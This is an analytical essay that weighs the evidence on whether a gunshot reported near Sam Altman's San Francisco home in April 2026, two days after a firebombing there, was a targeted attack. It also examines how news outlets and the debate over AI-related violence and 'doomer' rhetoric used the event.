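The main evidence that Altman was targeted is that the Honda made a second pass and stopped outside the property, according to the initial police report. Its return suggests that someone in the car was interested in that stretch of street.

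A car might also double back at 1:40 in the morning for an ordinary reason, such as a missed turning or a search for parking. The Next Web reported that police traced the car to "a nearby address", and SFist (2026) also placed the arrests close to Altman's home. Police have not said whether either of the two people arrested lived at the address where officers found them. If one did, the second pass is much weaker evidence that Altman's home was targeted than it would be for a car from across the city, because people often drive past the houses near their own.

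The direction of the shot would be better evidence of the target than the car's movements, but almost nothing about it is public. Engadget reported that a round was fired "at" one side of the property, but The Next Web, citing The San Francisco Standard, wrote "on" instead, so Engadget's wording is weaker evidence than it seems.

The passenger's position could help show whether the shot was aimed at Altman. The front passenger in an American car sits on the right, so if Altman's property was on that side, theıpassenger's hand came out towards it. If the property was on the left, the gun was on the far side of the car from his home and nearer to whoever lives opposite. The published accounts do not give the direction the car was facing, but anyone who has watched the surveillance footage probably knows it.

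ABC News went furthest in describing an attack, reporting that the two allegedly fired "from a vehicle at Altman's home", but it added that it was "unclear if the suspects deliberately targeted" the home. Even a confirmed bullet hole would not have shown that they did, since a stray bullet could have hit the house, though it would have made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

If police are right about who was in the car, the shooting looks unplanned. The Honda belonged to one of the two suspects, and it stopped with a readable number plate outside a house whose cameras had recorded a firebomber two days earlier. Someone planning an attack would normally have considered the risk of being identified. This is weak evidence, because some attackers don't mind being caught. By the prosecution's account, for example, Moreno-Gama planned for weeks and then went straight to OpenAI's headquarters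 carrying a document with his name on it.

But the man who wrote that document wanted people to know why he had acted. No similar message has come to light from the people in the Honda, who drove away. That fits recklessness better than a political attack, but it doesn't rule out intimidation, because a gunshot outside the home of a man whose gate had burned two days before would frighten him even without a note.

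### What the police left out

The press release names neither Altman nor a motive. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) noted this, despite the alleged targeting in its own headline. The omissions are little evidence either way about whether police saw a connection with Altman.

Investigators often keep a victim's name out of public documents. For example, the federal complaint over the firebombing called Altman "Victim-1", even though prosecutors think he was the target of that attack.

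The lack of a disclosed motive for the gunshot also reveals little. On Monday 13 April, Fox News noted that police had not released a possible motive for the firebombing either. ABC News's report on the gunshot cited sources who said it was not yet clear whether the firebombing was a mental health incident, the act of a disgruntled current or former employee, or domestic terrorism. Yet officers had taken the document about AI from Moreno-Gama on Friday 10 April, so police had held strong evidence of a motive for three days without mentioning it. They may have done the same with the gunshot, or they may equally have had nothing to disclose.

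The choice of a lesser offence is slight evidence against targeting, but a person can commit negligent discharge with any motive or none.

The best evidence against a political motive is probably that no outlet appears to have reported a post, message or remark about AI, Altman or OpenAI by either the woman or the man. Police published their names on the Sunday, so reporters could look for their writing as they did for Moreno-Gama's. Reporters found his within days. SFist, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, described several essays he had published on the newsletter platform Substack, including one called "A Eulogy for Man". He had also complained that many technology leaders "lack strong morals".

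A hostile post by either of the two people booked over the gunshot would have been a major story that week, so the lack of one is weak evidence that they had no grudge against Altman. Reporters had less reason to investigate them than the man charged with attempted murder, because they were booked for a lesser offence. Reporters also could not see private messages, and many people hold a grudge without writing about it.

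### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI made the firmest statement against the idea that Altman was targeted. On the Monday morning, a spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated and had no connection to Altman, and that nothing indicated that anyone was targeting his home. Fox paraphrased the spokesperson and reported no grounds for either claim.

"No indication" of targeting is a modest claim a day after the event, and it could be true simply because investigators had not got very far. The claim that the event had no connection to Altman is much stronger and would need positive evidence, such as a believable explanation given to police by the two people, or footage showing the gun pointed at the sky.

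OpenAI may well have had such a reason, since few people outside the police department were in a better position to know. Guards at Altman's property had heard the shot, and a camera there had recorded the car. The company was also in touch with the police and had said it was helping them investigate the firebombing.

The company also had reasons to play the event down: its employees were frightened, and talk of a second attack might have encouraged a third. But a second attack in three days would have brought Altman sympathy and strengthened his appeal for calmer rhetoric about AI, so a company concerned only with its public image might have been tempted to call it an attack. The denial deserves some weight for that reason, but an unexplained statement from an unnamed spokesperson cannot settle the question on its own.

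OpenAI does not seem to have pressed the claim that the gunshot was unrelated. When Gizmodo asked for comment for its gunshot article, a spokesperson emailed a general statement that democracy had no place for violence "against anyone, regardless of the AI lab they work at", thanked the police and expressed relief that nobody was hurt. The passages Gizmodo quoted do not mention the gunshot. OpenAI may have written them about the firebombing and reused them, in which case they are no evidence either way.

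Police neither supported nor contradicted the denial publicly. The Next Web reported that Monday that the department had not confirmed whether the shot was "directed at the property or coincidental".

### Whether they knew whose home it was

By that Sunday it was easy to find out where Altman lived. It had been somewhat harder before the firebombing, because a search of property records might not have turned up his name. According to The Next Web, he acquired the property in January 2025 through an affiliate that his cousin managed. The firebombing then put the house in the news, and Fox's article included photographs of it that a Chronicle photographer had taken from the street on the day of the attack.

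People staying nearby would have been especially likely to hear about the firebombing, since neighbours would talk about it, particularly with police and reporters outside the house. The short distance between the two addresses therefore supports both sides of the argument. It gives the Honda's occupants an ordinary reason to be on the street, but also makes them more likely to have known that Altman lived there.

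No published evidence shows whether the two people detained knew the house was Altman's. A search for his address or a message about his house on their phones would be strong evidence that they did, but police have not said whether they examined any phone. Police also have not disclosed what, if anything, the two said after officers detained them.

Even if the people in the car knew whose house it was, the shot may not have been hostile. A house in the news attracts sightseers, and a passenger might ride past, come back for a better look and fire a gun out of bravado. In that case the firebombing would have helped cause the gunshot, though nobody in the car had anything against Altman. No source has suggested this, but it fits the second pass and the stop about as well as an attack does, and it would mean OpenAI was right to say that nobody had targeted the home.

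The shot might also have been aimed at the house for reasons that had nothing to do with Altman or AI. The Washington Examiner valued the house at $27 million, and someone might resent such an expensive home without knowing or caring who owned it.

### Why the timing proves little

People suspected a connection mainly because the reported gunshot came about 46 hours after the firebombing. The Next Web wrote that the New Yorker investigation, the firebombing, Altman's plea for calm and the gunfire all fell "within 72 hours". But according to SFist, the magazine published its investigation on Monday 6 April, more than five days before the reported gunshot.

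Two unrelated violent events at one address in two days would be an unlikely coincidence, but an attack on a particular person's home is also rare, so the useful comparison is how likely each explanation is relative to the other.

As an invented example, suppose that someone fires a gun on any given block of Russian Hill, for reasons unrelated to the residents, once every ten years on average. The chance of such a shot on Altman's block in a particular two-day period would be about one in 1,800. If the chance that somebody would set out to shoot at his home in the two days after the firebombing was one in 1,000, targeting would be the more likely explanation, by nearly two to one. If that chance was only one in 10,000, coincidence would be more likely, by more than five to one. Nobody knows the real figures, and reasonable guesses could favor either explanation.

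Publicity about the firebombing makes both explanations more plausible. News of an attack can inspire imitators, which Altman evidently feared when he posted his family photograph. Anyone who already disliked him had also just learned that a stranger could get close enough to set fire to his gate.

But publicity also meant that even ordinary gunfire near the house was likely to become national news. A single shot that hurts nobody may normally go unreported or get only a line in a police log. That weekend, guards at the house had good reason to take a bang seriously, detectives were already investigating an attack at the same address, and reporters wanted any police report that mentioned the address.

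A shot fired in imitation of the firebombing and a pointless shot that everyone noticed would both be recorded as gunfire soon after the attack, so the timing does little to tell them apart. Evidence about what the people in the car knew and intended would help much more, but the public does not have it.

### Any link to Moreno-Gama

Officials addressed this question once, at a press conference held by the San Francisco police, the FBI and prosecutors on the evening of Monday 13 April. They said there was currently no evidence linking the Sunday shooting to Moreno-Gama, according to *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026), a report by the Houston television station KPRC. The report did not identify which official said this.

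The statement is stronger evidence than OpenAI's on this point because the San Francisco police were investigating both events. But it came very early in the investigation. The Associated Press reported that FBI agents had gone to Moreno-Gama's home in Texas only that morning and spent several hours there. KPRC reported that officials were still analysing evidence and "potential connections", including activity in the Houston area. The word "currently" matters because officials had found no link by Monday evening but had not ruled one out.

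They were also talking only about Moreno-Gama. Their statement would still be true if the shot came from an imitator who had never met him, so it does not support OpenAI's claim that nobody had targeted the home.

Moreno-Gama was in custody by Sunday, but he could have been part of a plan made earlier. No published evidence suggests such a plan, or any contact between him and the two people arrested on Sunday. He had come from Texas, while police described the woman as a San Francisco resident.

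The court documents support the same conclusion, though not strongly. Villalobos swore the federal complaint the day after the gunshot, naming Moreno-Gama as the only defendant and dating the offences to 10 April. An agent seeking an arrest warrant does not need to mention every related event, so the omission could mean very little. The state charges are better evidence because none of the 11 counts is for conspiracy.

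The bail hearing in May is perhaps more telling. The prosecutor wanted the judge to keep Moreno-Gama in jail as a danger to the public, and her reported argument was about his own planning and intent to kill. If she could have shown that associates of his fired a gun outside the same house after his arrest, she would have had a strong reason to say so.

Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, said the firebombing "was not spontaneous" and called it "planned, targeted, and extremely serious". Officials are not known to have described the gunshot in those terms.

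An imitator that weekend would most likely have been copying the firebombing rather than responding to Moreno-Gama's document, in which he wrote of advocating for others to kill. The document's contents became widely known only the following Monday, when the federal complaint appeared, so somebody following the news in San Francisco on Saturday night would probably have known about the fire but not the document.

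As of early December 2026, the police, the FBI and the courts appear to have said nothing further about a connection. The Next Web called the question "formally unresolved" on 13 April, and it still is. But a link is unlikely, because two sets of prosecutors have pursued Moreno-Gama for almost eight months and neither is known to have suggested that the people in the Honda had anything to do with him.

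### The woman who telephoned the hotel

The possible helper police were seeking was a young woman, according to records the Chronicle described in June. Maxwell reported for SFist that she had called Moreno-Gama's hotel on 8 April, two days before the firebombing, to request a late checkout for him. The authorities have not explained his trip to Redding that night.

Maxwell's article opens by saying that police think the caller "may be a co-conspirator". Further down, it says only that the call led police to consider whether the suspect was coordinating with somebody. It was natural for detectives to check this when someone else had requested a late checkout for a 20-year-old far from home. But a late checkout is an ordinary request, and a friend, a relative or somebody he had just met could have made it without knowing anything about a firebomb.

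There appears to be no report that police identified the caller, cleared her or arrested her. When Moreno-Gama came to court on 8 July, about four weeks after the news broke, ABC7 San Francisco reported his diagnosis, treatment and next hearing date, but did not mention an accomplice. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, complained afterwards of the District Attorney's "false narrative and oversimplification of the facts", but in the remarks ABC7 quoted she was talking about his mental health. The hearing was largely about scheduling, so the prosecution may have had no occasion to mention an accomplice.

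No source connects the caller with the arrests of 12 April. Maxwell's article does not mention those arrests, although SFist had covered them in April and the article describes another event from that day, the discovery of a gun in Moreno-Gama's hotel room. The arrest of a young woman that day is no reason to think she was the caller. Police had known her name since that Sunday, while the caller was still unidentified in the records the Chronicle obtained. Those records may be some weeks older than the news reports about them, so this does not completely rule out a match, but nobody has offered evidence for one.

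## How was the event reported, and how was it used in the argument over AI?

The San Francisco Standard broke the story on Sunday 12 April, writing that Altman's home "appears to have been the target of a second attack". Within days, other outlets described a house hit by bullets, a home attacked twice, and a backlash against AI that had turned violent. Hardly any of them had new information about the gunshot.

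### How the description hardened

In the initial police report, a passenger in a stopped car appeared to fire a gun. The Standard's opening went a little further by using the words "target" and "attack", which seem to have been its own interpretation. That interpretation was reasonable two days after a firebombing at the same house, and the Standard included the word "appears", which let readers know it might be wrong.

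Writers who relied on the Standard were not always so careful. Feiner, in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, an analysis for The Verge, wrote that the home "appeared to be targeted a second time" and credited the Standard. That is a fair summary, but Feiner also wrote of "the attackers' motivations", which assumes that there had been a second attack. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting* also cited the Standard, which had not reported that a bullet hit anything. (The headline writer may have meant "hit" as in "hit by a storm", but many readers would picture a bullet hole.)

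ABC News cited police for its claim that gunfire struck the home, but police had published no such claim. The Independent's *Shots fired at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) repeated it and added that, according to police, officers had arrested the two suspects for firing at Altman's residence. The press release does not identify a target. The Independent probably took the claim from ABC, since it used the same phrase, "struck by gunfire", and the same caveat that nobody knew whether the shooting was deliberately aimed at Altman's home. If so, a reader who saw both reports would have counted one unsupported claim as two sources.

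Fortune's account is harder to judge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, wrote that the home "was attacked twice in three days", but attributed hatred of AI only to the firebombing and noted that it was unclear whether the two people in the car had targeted Altman. Those details are careful, but "attacked twice" overstates what was known. Quiroz-Gutierrez also wrote that the attacks on Altman "show an escalating pattern of violence", and cited a shooting in Indianapolis earlier that month. The incidents hardly escalated, though. In date order, they were 13 rounds fired at a councilman's home, a firebomb thrown at Altman's, and a single round that is not known to have hit anything.

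The least supported account was probably Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026). The headline gives a motive for both events, but the article contains no evidence that either person arrested on Sunday had any opinion of OpenAI.

### The cautious versions

Other reporters covered the event without assuming an attack. Fox News described a "possible gunshot" fired "near" the home, and The Next Web also used "near". Heise online's *Attack on Sam Altman's home* placed the shots "in the immediate vicinity" and described any relation to Altman as still unclear. The German outlet did not quote OpenAI's denial, so a writer could see that the evidence was thin without it.

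Fortune was more careful two days after its "attacked twice" article. In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) wrote that someone had fired a gun near the property and that it remained unclear whether the shooting had targeted Altman "in any way". But later in the article, Nolan referred to "the attacks on Altman". The plural was convenient and seems to have been hard to avoid once other people were using it.

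The Associated Press report of 13–14 April on the charges against Moreno-Gama left out the gunshot, as did a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Both described the firebombing and what he allegedly did at OpenAI's headquarters. The firebombing was their main subject, so the omission may not reflect any judgement about the gunshot. But the Post mentioned the shooting in Indianapolis, about 2,000 miles away, as another possible case of violence over AI. Its reporters were evidently looking for related events, yet they left out the gunshot at the same house two days after the firebombing.

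The Post also quoted Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. On Monday 13 April, Covarrubias called "the attacks on Sam Altman's home" horrifying, probably with the gunshot in mind, but the article does not explain the plural.

### Which stories changed after OpenAI's denial

On the morning of Monday 13 April, OpenAI denied that the reported gunshot had any connection to Altman. Fox News, The Next Web and The Daily Wire all included the denial, though The Daily Wire's headline, "AI-Related Violence Spikes, CEO Targeted", contradicted it.

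ABC published its story before the denial, but a copy of the page that also showed headlines from 30 May had neither a correction nor OpenAI's statement about the gunshot. Engadget updated its story early on Tuesday 14 April with news about Moreno-Gama but did not add the denial, although it had left open whether the gunshot was an attack on Altman.

Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026), published on the Tuesday, is harder to excuse. It described the home as "the target of a second attack" without mentioning that OpenAI had said otherwise the day before. Reporters were free to doubt an unexplained denial from a company spokesperson, but they should have told readers about it.

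Some of the anger at the coverage was about privacy. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, a post in his newsletter about AI, Zvi Mowshowitz called the Standard's article the most irresponsible reaction because it gave Altman's address. A commenter he quoted complained that it also included a photograph of the outside of the house. Mowshowitz conceded that people could find the information elsewhere.

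### As evidence of rising violence

The gunshot mattered to the wider argument over AI because there were few similar cases. The main one was in Indianapolis, where somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of city councilman Ron Gibson on 6 April. Gibson had backed a data centre, the kind of large computing facility that AI runs on, and a note left under his doormat read "No Data Centers".

Writers grouped the three events in different ways. The Axios article said there was "no clear trend of AI-related violence to date", but suggested that events at Altman's home might be a turning point, and used the gunshot as its example when discussing fears of copycats. The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent* summarised a Barron's column that listed the gunshot between the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting. The sentence about the gunshot accurately said only that a man and a woman had been arrested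 for allegedly firing a gun outside the house, but the list implied a motive that nobody had established.

The reported gunshot is doubtful, and it was one of only three cases that week. Without it, the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting still support the claim that some opposition to AI had turned violent that April, since each came with a written message about AI. But they don't show that Altman's home was under repeated attack, a claim that depends entirely on the gunshot.

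Several specialists in political violence have since listed such cases without including the gunshot. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article in a West Point counterterrorism journal, begins with "two incidents in April 2026", the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting. The article is about how grievances over AI could lead to violence, so its examples had to be cases in which somebody had stated a grievance.

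The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) counted the same two incidents in May and described them as "planned and executed against symbolic targets". There is no public evidence that anyone planned the gunshot. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also listed those two incidents and cautioned that they "do not establish a unified movement". Neither organisation explained why it left the gunshot out. Both drew on Veilleux-Lepage's article and may have taken the two examples from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be.

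*To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) used a looser standard. Abrams, a fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, included an alleged plot to attack a cage-fighting event at the White House with explosive drones, although its connection with technology was slight. One suspect had allegedly been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres' use of water. Abrams still left out the gunshot, either because Abrams saw no connection with AI or because the event had dropped out of the news by June.

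*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a July report for The Wall Street Journal by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), described a surge of threats against AI companies and one "serious attempt at harm". It also described a man who slipped into the lobby of the AI company Anthropic on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". The report dated his visit to five days after the firebombing, though the gunshot was more recent, only three days before the visit.

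Two other tallies could not have included the gunshot under their criteria, so its absence from them is no evidence either way. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University, tracks threats and harassment against local officials, and Altman holds no public office. The Washington Post reported that the group had found at least six cases in the past year connected with AI or data centres. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) tracked online posts about data centres and found that a small fraction were explicit threats.

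### Who blamed the warnings

On the Sunday of the gunshot, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite". "Doomers" is a dismissive term for people who think AI could wipe out humanity. In a longer version that Feiner quoted, Krishnan called the violence "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Krishnan may have heard about the gunshot by then, but he does not mention it in the quoted words, and the Post presented them as a response to the firebombing.

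Jenkins, the District Attorney, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI at Monday's press conference, where she was discussing the charges against Moreno-Gama. Altman's own plea cannot have concerned the gunshot at all. He published his wish for "fewer explosions in fewer homes" on Friday 10 April, two days before it happened. (He later withdrew "incendiary", his word for the article about him, calling it "a bad word choice".)

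The firebombing gives this side a real argument. If the prosecution is right about who wrote the document, a young man who had spent two years on a forum about the dangers of AI tried to kill an AI executive and gave human extinction as his reason. One person quoted in a Fortune (2026) article about two protest groups warned that apocalyptic rhetoric could radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody explicitly called for violence.

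Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* took the argument furthest and most clearly relies on the gunshot. The essay opens by claiming that people tried to target Altman's home "twice in one weekend", and it describes "followers", in the plural, acting on what they have been taught. Yet all its evidence about ideology concerns Moreno-Gama, so without the gunshot it has only one alleged follower. It also wrongly places the Sunday arrests outside Altman's property and the three guns in the car.

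The essay's main argument is philosophical and does not need the gunshot. It asks why someone who believes that AI threatens everybody's life would stop at petitions, and claims that no prominent figure has answered. But Soares has, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mowshowitz wrote that violence doesn't work and would be immoral even if it did. These answers are adequate, because burning a gate, or even killing one chief executive, would leave every other AI company at work and discredit the people asking governments to intervene.

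### How safety groups replied

Groups that warn about AI quickly condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, did so on the Friday, before the gunshot. PauseAI condemned "this attack", in the singular, and accused some commentators of having "seized on this incident" to make the movement look extremist. It argued that peaceful organisations give frightened people an alternative to acting alone. The Next Web reported that a PauseAI forum moderator had previously warned Moreno-Gama that he could be removed for advocating violence.

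PauseAI has an obvious interest in making that argument, though it may well be right. Moreno-Gama's presence on the forum fits both accounts. What he read there may have made him more frightened, or he may have joined because he was already frightened. Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of extinction, wrote that nobody yet knew which was true. He also asked people on his own side to stop calling AI developers murderers and describing violence as the inevitable result of letting them continue.

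Others pointed out that AI companies had issued the same warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This shared history is a good reply to anyone who blames only the industry's critics, but it does not show that the warnings are harmless, since a frightened reader could react just as badly to them if they came from Altman.

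Covarrubias came closest to accepting both points. He told the Post that it was wrong to blame people who work on AI safety for "these incidents". But he also said that others could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". That seems right. A true warning can still move an unstable person to violence, so showing that it had done so would not settle whether people should stop giving the warning.

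Few people in this dispute discussed the gunshot directly. Mowshowitz did, writing that there had been "at least one attempt at violence, and potentially two". He quoted OpenAI's denial and declined to comment further until more was known. But elsewhere in the same post he treated the gunshot as an attack, complaining that people on Instagram had cheered the firebombing and encouraged "what would become the second attack".
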